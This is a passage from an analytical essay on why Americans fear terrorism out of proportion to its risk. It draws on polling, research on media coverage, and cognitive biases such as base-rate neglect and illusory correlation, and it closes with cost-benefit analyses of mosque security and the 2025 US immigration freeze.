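The wording changed a little over the years. In 1995, for example, Gallup asked about an attack like the one in Oklahoma City. The margin of error is about four points, and larger in polls where only half the sample got the question, so small changes between polls are not meaningful.

The large movements in worry are hard to explain by changes in the danger. Worry fell by 24 points in under eight weeks in the autumn of 2001, although nobody had learned in that time that another 9/11 was much less likely. It rose nine points from June to July 2005, after an attack in another country. In February 2003 it jumped when officials issued a warning and dropped ten days later, without any attack. It reached 49% in June 2015, before either of that year's two deadliest attacks in the United States.

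Worry also doesn't fall to match the long quiet periods. Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026) puts the average since 1995 at 41%, only slightly above the present figure. From 2002 to 2016, terrorists killed an average of about eight Americans a year in the United States, but worry didn't fall below 28% in any poll during those years.

Some of the fear probably comes from confusing the chance of an attack somewhere in the country with the chance of being a victim. In December 2015, according to Gallup's *Terrorism*, 67% of Americans thought further attacks were likely. They were right, because a gunman killed 49 people in Orlando six months later. But 51% worried about their own families, although one more attack in a country of 320 million people is very unlikely to harm any given family.

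### What people hear about

Americans rarely meet terrorists, so nearly everything they know about terrorism comes from the news. Kearns, Betus and Lemieux (2019), in *Why Do Some Terrorist Attacks Receive More Media Attention Than Others?*, counted newspaper and CNN.com articles about 136 terrorist attacks in the United States from 2006 to 2015. They treated several attacks by the same person as one and kept only the 3,541 articles that were mainly about the attack, the attacker or the victims. More than a quarter of the attacks got no coverage at all.

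Muslims carried out 17 of the 136 attacks (12.5%) and received 50.4% of the coverage. This is about 105 articles for each attack by a Muslim and 15 for each of the others, a ratio of seven to one. Here are some of the attacks that killed people:

| Attack | Attacker | Killed | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | Muslims | 3 | 460 |
| Fort Hood army base, 2009 | Muslim | 13 | 400 |
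| Black church in Charleston, 2015 | white supremacist | 9 | 160 |
| Jewish sites in Kansas, 2014 | white supremacist | 3 | 70 |
| Sikh temple in Wisconsin, 2012 | white supremacist | 6 | 70 |

Factors other than religion explain part of the seven-to-one ratio. Reporters write more about an attack if it kills more people, if the target is the government or if the police arrest somebody, since an arrest leads to a trial. Kearns and colleagues used a regression to hold these factors constant, and estimated that an attack by a Muslim got 357% more coverage than a similar attack by somebody else, or about 4.6 times as much. Leaving out Boston and Fort Hood made little difference to this estimate. The gap was much wider in the five national outlets (8.6 times as much) than in the other newspapers (3.3 times).

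The size of the effect is uncertain. The data include only 17 attacks by Muslims, and the reported standard error implies a 95% interval from about 2 to 10 times as much coverage. Attacks by unknown perpetrators, 40% of the cases, had to be counted as non-Muslim, and unsolved attacks tend to get little coverage. Allowing separately for attacks with no known attacker or group lowered the estimate from 4.6 to between 3.1 and 3.3 times. The estimate could not be adjusted for manhunts, such as the search for the Boston bombers, which shut down the city.

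The comparison also depends on whether coverage should be proportional to all attacks or only to deadly ones. Of the 136 attacks, 82% killed nobody, and many readers would think it reasonable for newspapers to concentrate on the rest. On Kriegman's list for 2011 to 2015, Islamists were seven of the 24 terrorist killers, or 29%. Half of the coverage is still too much by that standard, but it is less than twice that share. The years and the lists don't match exactly, so this is only a rough check.

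News coverage affects fear through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people heard lists of well-known men and women, with the men more famous in some lists and the women in others. In the original version, 80 of 99 people wrongly thought the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. Famous names are easier to remember, and so are attacks with 460 articles about them. Our World in Data points out that the rarest and deadliest attacks become the easiest to recall.

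Availability works well when memory is a fair sample. If a farmer can easily remember a field flooding, it probably floods often. Availability fails when editors have chosen the examples people remember. Kearns and colleagues didn't test whether unequal coverage makes anyone more afraid, and they say its effect on public opinion was beyond their study. The earlier research they cite found that people who see more coverage of terrorism think their own risk is higher, but frightened people may also choose to watch more of it.

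#### An endless supply of true stories

Unequal coverage isn't necessary for the news to mislead. Scott Alexander's point about Chinese robbers was that a large group supplies as many true stories of wrongdoing as anyone could want. In Slate Star Codex he adds that somebody who described one such robbery every ten seconds, for twelve hours a day, could go on for four months and still have shown nothing. (It would actually take nearly eight. Four months assumes talking round the clock.)

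The same arithmetic applies to the groups in the terrorism figures. At the ordinary national rate of about 1 murder per 20,000 people a year, 3 million American Muslims would commit about 150 murders a year. A website could accurately report nearly three of them a week, even though Muslims would be no more likely than other Americans to commit murder.

Alexander's own example is the belief in a "war on police". In 2015, 58% of likely voters in the United States thought there was one, although the year was on course to have fewer officers shot dead than any other since 1887 except 2013. He calculated that even if the police faced only the average person's risk of being murdered, there would be two murdered officers a week to report. That looks too high, since roughly 750,000 officers at an annual risk of 1 in 20,000 would give about 38 murders a year. But even that rate, about one every ten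 days, would give the news a steady supply of killings to report.

He also asks readers how many horrifying stories of police brutality they have heard. Most people don't know whether the country has 100,000 police officers or 5 million, so they can't turn the stories into a rate.

### How large people think the group is

Americans greatly overestimate the size of minorities. In 2022 the polling company YouGov asked people to guess what percentage of American adults belonged to each of 43 groups. The average guess for Muslims was 27%, while the true figure is about 1%.

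*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) attributes these overestimates to how people estimate proportions in general, rather than to fear or the media. Its analysis of 100,170 estimates from 22 countries found that people overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones whatever the subject. Americans make the same mistakes about how many of their compatriots own a washing machine or have a valid passport. People who are unsure of a proportion move their guess towards a middling value, which greatly raises their estimates of small groups.

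Psychologists usually describe this with log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If people's idea of a typical proportion is 50%, for which the log odds are zero, then

log odds of the guess = γ × log odds of the true proportion

where γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and shows how much weight people put on what they know. A γ of 1 means a perfect guess, and a γ of 0 means that people answer 50% to everything. For Muslims, the true odds are 1 to 99 and the log odds are −4.6. With γ at 0.25, the log odds of the guess are −1.15, which is a guess of 24%. The table applies the same γ to four other groups in YouGov's polls.

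| Group | True share | Guess from the formula | Average guess in the polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 0.6% | 22% | 21% |
| Muslim | 1% | 24% | 27% |
| Jewish | 2% | 27% | 30% |
| Gay or lesbian | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Bisexual | 4% | 31% | 29% |

The value of 0.25 comes from fitting these same figures, so the close match doesn't test the formula, but it shows that a single habit could produce almost all of the error for five very different minorities. Estimates for Muslims and Jews are three points above what the formula gives, so a small part of the error may be specific to those two groups.

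Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, replied that people moving their guesses towards the middle can't fully explain the overestimates. In their experiments, people saw sets of faces of which 45% were Black, and estimated the share at more than 50%. Moving a guess towards the middle can't push it past the middle. People also overestimated a 25% share of Black faces by more than a 25% share of White faces. Kardosh and Sklar's explanation is that people notice and remember members of minorities more. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, had already disputed this. They pointed out that people also overestimate a few blue marbles among red ones, and that the claim about an extra social effect depended on one experiment. Kardosh's team repeated that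 experiment after registering their plan, and got the same result.

Both explanations can be true. Guay and colleagues are very probably right about most of the error, because people's errors about washing machines are hard to explain otherwise. But the European data in *Terrorism and misperceptions*, in which past attacks increased people's errors about Muslims and immigrants, suggest that fear adds to it. So does research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered*, which found that people overestimate the presence of groups they see as a threat to their values.

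The evidence that these errors cause fear is weak. In a 2025 experiment with 3,906 Americans, YouGov told half of them the true sizes of several groups, including transgender people, and their opinions on public bathrooms and gun laws barely changed. Among those told nothing, people who thought transgender people were a large group were, if anything, slightly less in favour of restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. But Kardosh and Sklar cite an experiment of their own in which people who learned the true share of a minority became more supportive of policies to promote diversity, so the result may depend on the question.

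Overestimating a minority's size should make each member seem less dangerous. Kurzman associated 27 Muslim Americans a year with violent extremism. That is 1 in 110,000 of the real Muslim population, but it would be only 1 in 3.4 million if 27% of Americans were Muslim. People don't do this calculation, and they probably imagine a larger group with proportionally more attackers in it.

### Judging by fit

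People who know the right numbers may still not use them. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) argued in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people judge probability by representativeness, or how well a case fits their picture of a category, and ignore how common the category is. This is called base-rate neglect.

In their best-known experiment, 85 people read that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another 86 read that the numbers were reversed. Both groups then read the same five short descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One man was described as careful and conservative, with no interest in politics and a liking for carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

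Bayes's rule gives the correct difference between the two sets of answers, even though nobody knows how informative the descriptions are. The descriptions were identical, so their likelihood ratios were too, and they cancel out:

(70 ÷ 30) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) = 5.44

The odds should therefore have been 5.44 times as high for people who thought most of the men were engineers. If the others said 50%, these people should have said about 84%. On average, the others said 50% and these people said 55%.

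The participants understood the base rate. When they judged a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% or 70%. But they dropped the base rate when they read about Dick, a childless 30-year-old whose colleagues liked him. The description gave no clue to his profession, yet the median answer was 50% in both groups.

The woman in Perth is like somebody reading about Dick. If she knew only that a Muslim had moved in somewhere in her city, she might sensibly think he was almost certainly harmless. But she knows that her neighbour keeps to himself, prays regularly and gets angry about wars in the Middle East. If 80% of terrorist plotters and 20% of harmless Muslims fit this description, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the chance that he is a plotter from 1 in 1.1 million a year to 1 in 275,000. If she judges him only by how well he fits her idea of a terrorist, she ignores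 how small that chance still is.

People do neglect base rates, but psychologists have often overstated how much. Even in the original experiment, the five-point difference was statistically significant, so people gave the base rate a little weight. When Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues repeated the task in 1988 and let participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, the participants used the base rates much more. Jonathan Koehler reviewed the research in 1996 and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and that the degree depends on how the problem is presented. These experiments used rates like 30% and 70%, so they don't show whether people handle a rate like one in a million better or worse, though there is no reason to expect better.

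Koehler also thought that ignoring a base rate can be reasonable, since base rates in real life are often out of date or come from the wrong reference class. A doctor who sees a broken bone on an X-ray needn't ask how common fractures are. Base-rate neglect is a serious mistake only when the specific evidence is weak and the category is rare. Both are true when someone suspects a neighbour who fits their picture of a terrorist, because the resemblance is very weak evidence and terrorists are very rare.

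### Seeing a link between two rare things

People can also see a connection between a group and bad behaviour when there is none. In 1976 the psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford had students read 39 sentences, each describing something a member of group A or group B had done. The groups had no other names, so students could not bring existing prejudices to them. Group A was twice as large as group B, and good behaviour was more common than bad by the same ratio in both groups.

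| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good acts in the sentences | 18 | 9 |
| Bad acts in the sentences | 8 | 4 |
| Good acts, as participants remembered them | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| Bad acts, as participants remembered them | 5.8 | 6.2 |

In an experiment by Hamilton and Gifford, 31% of each group's acts were bad. When participants later had to say which group each act belonged to, they assigned more than half of the bad ones to the smaller group. By their answers, 25% of the larger group's acts were bad and 40% of the smaller group's, a relative risk of 1.6 when the true one was 1. Hamilton and Gifford called this an illusory correlation. They thought that a bad act by a member of the smaller group stands out because both the act and the group are unusual, so people remember it better.

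A second experiment made good acts rarer than bad ones, and participants overrated the smaller group, which means the effect doesn't come from hostility to small groups. Brian Mullen and Craig Johnson combined the results of dozens of such tests in 1990 and found a reliable, moderate effect that was stronger when the rare acts were bad.

Its cause is less certain. Klaus Fiedler argued in 1991 that ordinary forgetting is enough. People who have seen 26 acts by group A have a fairly clear idea that most were good. They have seen only 13 by group B, so their idea of that group is vaguer and closer to an even split of good and bad. On this view, people misjudge the minority because they have less evidence that it is mostly decent, not because they remember its bad acts especially well. A person who has met few Muslims or transgender people may be in the same position.

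Illusory correlation explains some fears better than others. It fits the fear of asylum seekers in south Tel Aviv, where their crime rate was about the same as other residents'. It can't fully explain why Americans link Muslims with terrorism, because that link is partly real. American Muslims were about 43 times as likely as other Americans to commit a terrorist killing from 2011 to 2015. The question there is why people mistake a high relative risk for a high probability.

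### Stereotypes and the members who stand out

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Katherine Coffman, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed an answer in *Stereotypes* (2016). They turned Kahneman and Tversky's representativeness into a formula. A type of person is representative of a group if it is more common there than in some comparison group:

R = P(type | group) ÷ P(type | comparison group)

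People then give too much weight to types with a high R, because these come to mind first. For instance, many Americans think of Floridians as old. About 17% of Floridians were 65 or over at the time, compared with about 13% of other Americans. Old people were therefore representative of Florida, although about five in six Floridians were under 65.

There are several ways to write the extra weight. The one that three of these economists use in later work is

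believed P(type | group) = P(type | group) × R^θ ÷ Z

where θ (theta) measures how strongly representativeness distorts the belief, and Z is whatever number makes the believed probabilities add up to 1. If θ is 0, beliefs are accurate.

In the United States from 2011 to 2015, about 1 in 2.1 million Muslims committed a terrorist killing in a given year, compared with about 1 in 90 million other people, so R is 43 for killers. For people who commit no such killing, R is almost exactly 1, and Z is also close to 1 unless θ is large. The believed rate is therefore roughly the true rate multiplied by 43^θ.

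| θ | Believed chance that a Muslim commits a terrorist killing in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 49,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 3.3 | 1 in 10 |

In this model, the higher a group's risk is relative to other groups, the more people overestimate its absolute risk. Economists say the exaggeration has a "kernel of truth" because it starts from a real difference between the groups. Their estimates of θ from professional forecasts of things like interest rates are mostly around 1 or less. At 1, the believed risk is 43 times too high but still far below one in ten, so the model can explain only part of why somebody would think that one in ten Muslims is a terrorist.

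The model also implies that the stereotype people apply to someone depends on whom they compare him with. The neighbour in Perth stands out as a Muslim among the other men on his street, but as a man when compared with his wife. After an attack, people may grow wary of Muslims rather than men, even though most killers are men, because reporters and viewers are nearly all comparing religions or nations then.

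Bordalo and colleagues tested the model in laboratory experiments with made-up groups and on surveys in which Americans guessed the opinions of liberals and conservatives. As the model predicts, people's beliefs about a group changed depending on which group it was compared with, and people exaggerated real political differences.

The model works badly for beliefs with no kernel of truth. In the Pew Research Center's 2017 survey, American Muslims were slightly less likely than the general public to say that killing civilians for a cause was often or sometimes justified. This puts R slightly below 1, so the model predicts that people will, if anything, underestimate how common this opinion is among Muslims. Anybody who thinks it is typical of Muslims has started from wrong figures, which could easily come from news coverage.

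### From a few cases to a whole kind

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie thinks that some beliefs about groups are not about proportions. She studies generics, general statements without a word like "all" or "most", such as "tigers have stripes". Nobody can state in numbers when a generic is true. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true, though only adult females do, and so does "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though fewer than one mosquito in a hundred carries it. "Books are paperbacks" sounds false, though most books are.

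Leslie explains the mosquito example in *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017) by arguing that people generalise much faster about dangers than about other things. If a few members of a kind do something harmful or horrifying, people attribute it to the whole kind, as long as they think the other members are capable of it. A few shark attacks are enough for people to accept "sharks attack bathers". In the same way, she argues, a few murders can lead people to accept "Muslims are terrorists", and no statistic about peaceful Muslims directly contradicts that sentence, because it doesn't mean that most Muslims are violent.

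The damage comes from what listeners infer from a generic. In a 2010 study by Andrei Cimpian and colleagues, adults accepted generics about invented animals even when many of the animals lacked the property, but other adults who heard only the generic took it to mean that nearly all of them had it. So one person can form a generic from a handful of cases, and the next can infer from it that almost everyone in the group is like that. In 2012, Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek found that adults and four-year-olds who heard generics about an invented kind of people called Zarpies became more likely to think that Zarpies shared a deep nature.

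Judging a whole group by one member makes sense with animals. Someone who has seen a snake kill a dog should avoid every snake of that species, because they are very alike and nothing is lost by leaving them alone. But a faith with nearly two billion followers includes every kind of person, and avoiding them all harms them.

Leslie's account seems to predict too much. People think of men and women as deeply different kinds, and men commit most of the world's murders, yet hardly anybody accepts the sentence "men are murderers". She could reply that everyone knows dozens of harmless men. That is plausible, and it would mean that familiarity can block a generalisation, so the people most open to a similar one about Muslims would be those who know none. The account also doesn't predict how afraid people will be. Many people agree that mosquitoes carry West Nile virus but aren't afraid enough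 to give up picnics.

### Dread

Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) is the classic study of why some dangers frighten people far more than others that kill as many. In one of the surveys it describes, people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power first, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths a year. Laypeople could also estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but their rankings of risk depended on other things.

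Slovic and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether those exposed had chosen the risk. Most of these qualities fell into two groups, and the ratings within each group tended to rise and fall together. They called the more important group dread. A hazard scores high on dread if it feels uncontrollable, kills many people at once, and threatens people who didn't choose it. The other group covers whether a hazard is new, invisible or poorly understood. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Terrorism has nearly all the qualities that make up dread, while bathtubs have none of them.

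Researchers in many countries have found similar patterns. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the high correlations between perceived risk and qualities such as dread come from averaging everyone's answers, and that these qualities explain only about a fifth to a quarter of the differences between individuals. So dread explains differences between risks, such as why a country fears terrorism more than bathtubs, better than it explains why some people are more afraid than others.

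Slovic thought that the public means more by "risk" than a number of deaths and that an expert who ignores this is missing something, so he didn't regard dread as simply a mistake. People who dread catastrophes are responding partly to the small chance of very many deaths at once. A hazard that averages 12 deaths a year but once killed 2,979 people in a morning is different from one that averages 12 and never kills more than two at a time.

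#### Neglecting probability

In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and almost stop considering how likely it is.

His main evidence was an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee from 2001. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of something unpleasant, and these were the median answers:

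| | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid to avoid losing money roughly in proportion to the probability of the loss. To avoid the shock, they paid less than one and a half times as much when the risk was 99 times as high. If people respond to terrorism as they did to the shock, telling them that their risk has fallen from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 19 million, or giving them any other small number, will do very little to calm them.

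Sunstein applied this to the snipers who shot dead ten people around Washington in October 2002. For three weeks, people avoided petrol stations and schools cancelled outdoor sports. About 5 million people lived in the area, so the risk of being killed by the snipers in that time was about 1 in 500,000. The average American's risk of being murdered in any three weeks is about 1 in 350,000. Residents were reacting to the thought of being shot, though the snipers had less than doubled the ordinary risk of murder.

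The experimental support for probability neglect has since weakened. Another experiment in Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper offered people a choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Many Labs 2, which repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of participants, repeated this one and didn't find the effect. Other psychologists have suggested that people simply find it harder to put a price on shocks than on sums of money. It is probably safer to say that strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability than that they make people ignore it.

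#### Why deliberate harm frightens more

Murders alarm people more than deaths from falling furniture, partly because of what each death implies about the future. Slovic compared accidents to signals. A train crash that kills many people may cause little public alarm if everyone understands how trains crash, while a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can cause a great deal, because it may be the first of many. A murder for a cause is alarming in the same way, since it shows that somebody wants people like the victim dead and that others may agree. To that extent the extra fear is reasonable. After 9/11 nobody knew how many more hijackers there were, so the 59% who were worried in October 2001 had good reason to be.

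But deliberate harm also seems worse when it implies nothing further. In a 2008 experiment, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner gave people electric shocks of the same strength. Participants who thought a partner had chosen to shock them rated the shocks as more painful than those who thought the partner hadn't known. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske (2013) had people read about a company boss whose decision had cost his employees part of their pay, and showed them a list of the amounts. Those who thought he had done it on purpose gave a higher total, although the list was the same. If people overestimate an exact sum in front of them when they are angry at its cause, they are unlikely to be more accurate about deaths they only half remember.

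### False alarms that are worth having

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse defends anxious reactions by comparing them to smoke detectors, which people set to go off for burnt toast because missing a real fire would be so much worse. In his example, running from a noise in the bushes uses 200 calories, and staying when the noise is a predator does damage worth 20,000. The animal should run whenever

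chance of a predator > 200 ÷ 20,000 = 1%

so 99 alarms in 100 can be false without anything being wrong with the animal. Somebody who counted only the false alarms would call it irrational.

The best general defence of the habits described here is that a creature that generalised slowly about dangers, or waited for a base rate before moving, would sometimes die as a result. But for an alarm to be worthwhile at a chance of one in a million, a miss has to be a million times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true of a second glance at an abandoned bag. Most reactions to a neighbour or a stranger last longer than a glance, and they can create other dangers, as they did for the Americans who avoided planes after 9/11 and died on the roads instead.

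The defence also assumes that better information isn't available. That is true for an animal, which can't look up how many noises turn out to be predators. But Americans in 2026 have fifty years of attack counts, and they worry about as much as they did in 1996, before 9/11, when 35% to 39% were afraid for their families.

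## When fear or caution is reasonable

A one-in-a-million danger can be worth avoiding if avoiding it is easy, and a much larger one can be worth accepting if the alternative is worse. A precaution makes sense when

probability of the harm × size of the harm × share of it the precaution prevents > cost of the precaution

Nesse's animal, which runs from a noise in the bushes, follows this rule with calories as the unit. Economists usually measure the harm of human deaths in money. If a million people would each pay $15 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $15 million to save one life on average, so economists say they value a life at $15 million. Mueller's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (Cato Institute, 2022) uses the same figure for deaths from terrorism, which is the doubled value suggested to the Department of Homeland Security.

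The downsides of a precaution include the harm it does to other people. Suspicion often seems to have no downside because the person who avoids a harmless man gives up very little, while the man bears most of the harm.

The rule applies to actions. The woman in Perth may not be able to stop the sudden fear she feels when her neighbour's car pulls in, but she can choose whether to act on it and whether to spend the evening reading about attacks.

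### Avoiding a neighbour

By Sageman's count, the chance that her neighbour is involved in a terrorist plot of any kind is about 1 in 1.1 million a year. Suppose that every plotter would certainly kill the boy next door, and that keeping her son out of the yard would certainly save him. The precaution would then be worth

$15 million ÷ 1.1 million = about $14 a year

That estimate is far too high, because plotters nearly always attack strangers in public places. If one plotter in a thousand would harm the boy next door, the precaution is worth about 1.4 cents a year. A year of afternoons in the yard is worth more than that to almost any child, and the precaution also insults the neighbour.

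The answer changes if she learns something about the man himself. The table uses the chances calculated earlier, and the last one comes from the invented country.

| What she knows | Chance of violence in a year | Value of keeping her son away if every attacker would kill him | Value if one in a thousand would |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is Muslim | 1 in 1.1 million | $14 | 1.4 cents |
| He says that killing civilians is often justified | 1 in 28,000 | $540 | 54 cents |
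| He has told a friend he will attack, named the place and bought a weapon | 1 in 11 | $1.4 million | $1,400 |

In the last case she should call the police, and her son is only a small part of the reason. If the attack would kill five people, the call is worth up to $6.8 million. The man would be harmless ten times out of eleven, but a police visit would hurt him far less than an attack would hurt its victims.

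Parents accept small risks to their children all the time, because children kept from every risk could not have a proper life. Even a parent who would put no price on her son's life, and so thinks any reduction in danger is worthwhile, drives him to school, though the car is a far greater danger to him than the man next door.

### A congregation paying for guards

An average risk can hide a much higher one for the people attackers target. The Bondi gunmen killed at least 15 people in a country of about 27 million. Spread over ten years, that is a risk of 1 in 18 million a year for the average Australian. But the gunmen fired on a Chanukah celebration, and Australia has about 117,000 Jews. If all the victims had been Jewish, the risk for a Jewish Australian would be about 1 in 78,000 a year, more than 200 times the average.

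Kurzman found the same pattern for 2016, when an American Muslim was several times as likely to be killed for being Muslim as an average American was to be killed by a Muslim extremist (1 in 6 million). He bases the risk for Muslims on four victims: Khalid Jabara in Tulsa and three people in New York, one of them an imam.

Jabara's family were Lebanese Christians, though the man next door abused them as Muslims and Arabs. His death therefore doesn't belong in a rate for the country's 3 million Muslims. Excluding it leaves three deaths, a risk of 1 in a million. The 95% Poisson interval runs from about 1 in 4.8 million to 1 in 340,000, so even the low end is higher than the 1 in 6 million risk of being killed by a Muslim extremist. Most of the deaths behind that 1 in 6 million came from the Orlando nightclub attack. Without it, Muslim extremists killed five people that year, a risk of 1 in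 65 million.

The neighbour who killed Jabara had already run over Jabara's mother with a car and was out on bail at the time of the shooting. The Jabaras had excellent reason to fear that particular man because of what he had done.

On 18 May 2026 two teenagers attacked the Islamic Center of San Diego and killed three people. Beck and Ware (2026), in *At a Mosque in San Diego, Trump's Counterterrorism Strategy Falls Flat*, describe manifestos that called for a race war and praised the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. According to CSIS figures they cite, the American far right killed over 100 people in 152 attacks from 2016 to 2025, including worshippers at a synagogue in Pittsburgh and shoppers at a Walmart in a mostly Latino area of El Paso. Muslim, Jewish and Latino Americans who feel more afraid than the average American may be judging their risk correctly.

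Before the shooting, the mosque had a fence, cameras and armed guards, according to KPBS's *Victims of Islamic Center shooting identified* (2026), and had received $600,000 in federal security grants over ten years, according to Religion News Service (2026). A guard, Amin Abdullah, exchanged fire with the attackers outside and used his radio to start locking the building down. He and two members of the community died. The police chief said Abdullah's actions kept the attackers away from the larger part of the mosque, where as many as 140 children were within 15 feet of the attackers.

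Whether another mosque should hire a guard depends on its own risk. The Bureau of Justice Assistance (2026), part of the US Justice Department, offers up to $150,000 over three years for police or private guards at religious gatherings, so take $50,000 a year as the cost. A 2020 survey counted 2,769 mosques in the United States. If attackers try to massacre worshippers at one of them every ten years, the chance for an average mosque is about 1 in 28,000 a year. Then

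$50,000 × 28,000 ÷ $15 million = about 93 deaths

which is how many a guard would have to prevent in each attack to be worth the money. That is possible, given the 140 children in San Diego, but it is a lot to expect.

A large, well-known mosque that regularly receives threats might have ten times the average risk, and a guard there would need to prevent about nine deaths per attack to justify the cost. The San Diego mosque had received hateful mail, and people had driven past cursing. On those assumptions, hiring guards there was sensible given what was known at the time. Cheaper measures are easier to justify. Door locks that cost $500 a year would need to prevent only about one death per attack at an average mosque.

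The same arithmetic gives weaker support to the largest proposals. Jewish Insider's *Nonprofit groups requested more than $1.3 billion in security aid in 2025* (2026) reports on a bill that would authorise $1 billion a year for security at religious and other nonprofit buildings. At $15 million a life, the spending would have to save 67 lives a year to justify its cost, several times as many as the far right kills in an average year. Israel National News (2026) argues that the need is clear because barriers and a guard stopped a man who drove his car at Temple Israel in Michigan in March 2026. That is good evidence that such measures work, but it doesn't show how many of the more than 8,000 applicants need them.

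Supporters of security funding could reply that it does more than prevent deaths. People who are too frightened to pray together are harmed even if nobody ever attacks them, and a visible guard may reassure them enough to return. That benefit probably justifies spending somewhat more than preventing deaths alone would.

A mosque's guard, like those who guard nuclear material, watches for anyone who means harm, whatever their religion or colour. This lets the congregation protect itself without treating any group as suspects.

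### A government restricting a nationality

On 26 November 2025, someone shot two members of the West Virginia National Guard near the White House, killing Sarah Beckstrom, 20, and badly wounding Andrew Wolfe. Prosecutors charged Rahmanullah Lakanwal, an Afghan who had worked with a CIA-backed unit in Afghanistan and came to the United States in 2021. Kunzelman (2026) reported in *Suspect in deadly shooting of National Guard troops pleads not guilty* that he pleaded not guilty to 17 counts in June 2026.

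The government's response reached far beyond Afghans. Within two days, the immigration agency USCIS had stopped all asylum decisions, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS halts asylum decisions following National Guard shooting* (2025). On 2 December it froze applications for work permits, permanent residence and citizenship by people from 19 countries, and ordered a review of approvals already given to those who had arrived since January 2021. Two weeks later President Trump extended his entry restrictions to 39 countries, and the freeze soon covered those too.

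The Cato Institute counted seven people killed on American soil since 1975 by terrorists from the original 19 countries. That includes Beckstrom, assuming her killing was terrorism. Cuban-born terrorists killed five of the seven. An American's annual risk of being killed by a terrorist from any of the 19 countries was about 1 in 2 billion, and the risk from Afghan terrorists alone was 1 in 14.2 billion.

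Seven deaths in 51 years, valued at $15 million each, come to about $2 million a year. If the restrictions had prevented all seven and affected 50,000 people, they would have been worth about $41 a year per person affected.

#### The administration's reasons

USCIS's *Hold and Review of all Pending Asylum Applications* (2025) cites the shooting and an earlier plot by another Afghan, Nasir Ahmad Tawhedi, to attack Americans on election day in 2024. It accepts that the freeze would delay some applications but concludes that national security justified the burden.

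*Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals* (2025), a proclamation in the Federal Register, gives a fuller case. In some of the listed countries, people can buy false birth certificates, and criminal records are unreliable or missing, so American officials can't properly check who an applicant is. Terrorist groups operate freely in parts of others. Some governments refuse to take back citizens whom the United States wants to deport. Permanent residents are hard to remove, so admitting the wrong person is a serious mistake. The administration also wants to press governments to improve their records, and it eased restrictions on Turkmenistan after that country cooperated.

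Defenders of the policy can also fairly object to Cato's figure. The risk to an average American from Afghan terrorists is tiny partly because few Afghans live in the United States, so the figure doesn't measure the danger of admitting more. The government needs to know the danger per person admitted to judge that.

That can be estimated roughly for Afghans. The Afghan-born population grew from a few thousand in 1980 to around 200,000, which adds up to about 3 million person-years since 1975. One killing in that time gives

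$15 million ÷ 3 million = $5 a year for each Afghan resident

The upper end of the 95% Poisson interval for one event is 5.6 events, which would put the risk at $28 a year. Cato lists six other Afghan terrorists who killed nobody, one of whom injured 33 people with bombs in 2016, so counting injuries would raise the figure. Even at $28 a year, the risk over fifty years comes to $1,400, less than most workers earn in a month.

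Missing records make dangerous applicants harder to identify, but they don't make them common. They also seem to have little to do with this case. Cato notes that Lakanwal was a vetted member of his unit. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, said he was radicalised after reaching the United States, and a border check can't detect an intention formed four years later.

A supporter of the restrictions might say they are meant to prevent something much worse than the seven killings. An attack as deadly as 9/11 would cost about $45 billion at $15 million a life. If the freeze costs 50,000 people $20,000 a year each in lost wages and opportunities, it costs $1 billion a year and would have to prevent one such attack every 45 years to break even. That is conceivable, but the 9/11 hijackers came from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Lebanon, none of which is among the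 39 countries.

The case about overstayed visas is stronger, because overstaying is common enough for nationality to help predict it. Nearly 39% of visitors from The Gambia on student and exchange visas overstayed, according to the proclamation. That might justify stricter rules for Gambian students, but it has nothing to do with violence.

#### What the courts said

In June 2026 a federal judge in Rhode Island struck down the freeze, the reviews and a related policy. McConnell (2026), in *Dorcas International Institute of Rhode Island v. USCIS*, found no rational connection between two crimes by people from one country and a freeze on applicants from 39 countries. He also found that the agency had barely considered how the freeze would affect people. Those affected included a doctor who had to stop his hospital training when his work permit expired and a permanent resident whose citizenship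 interview the agency cancelled days beforehand.

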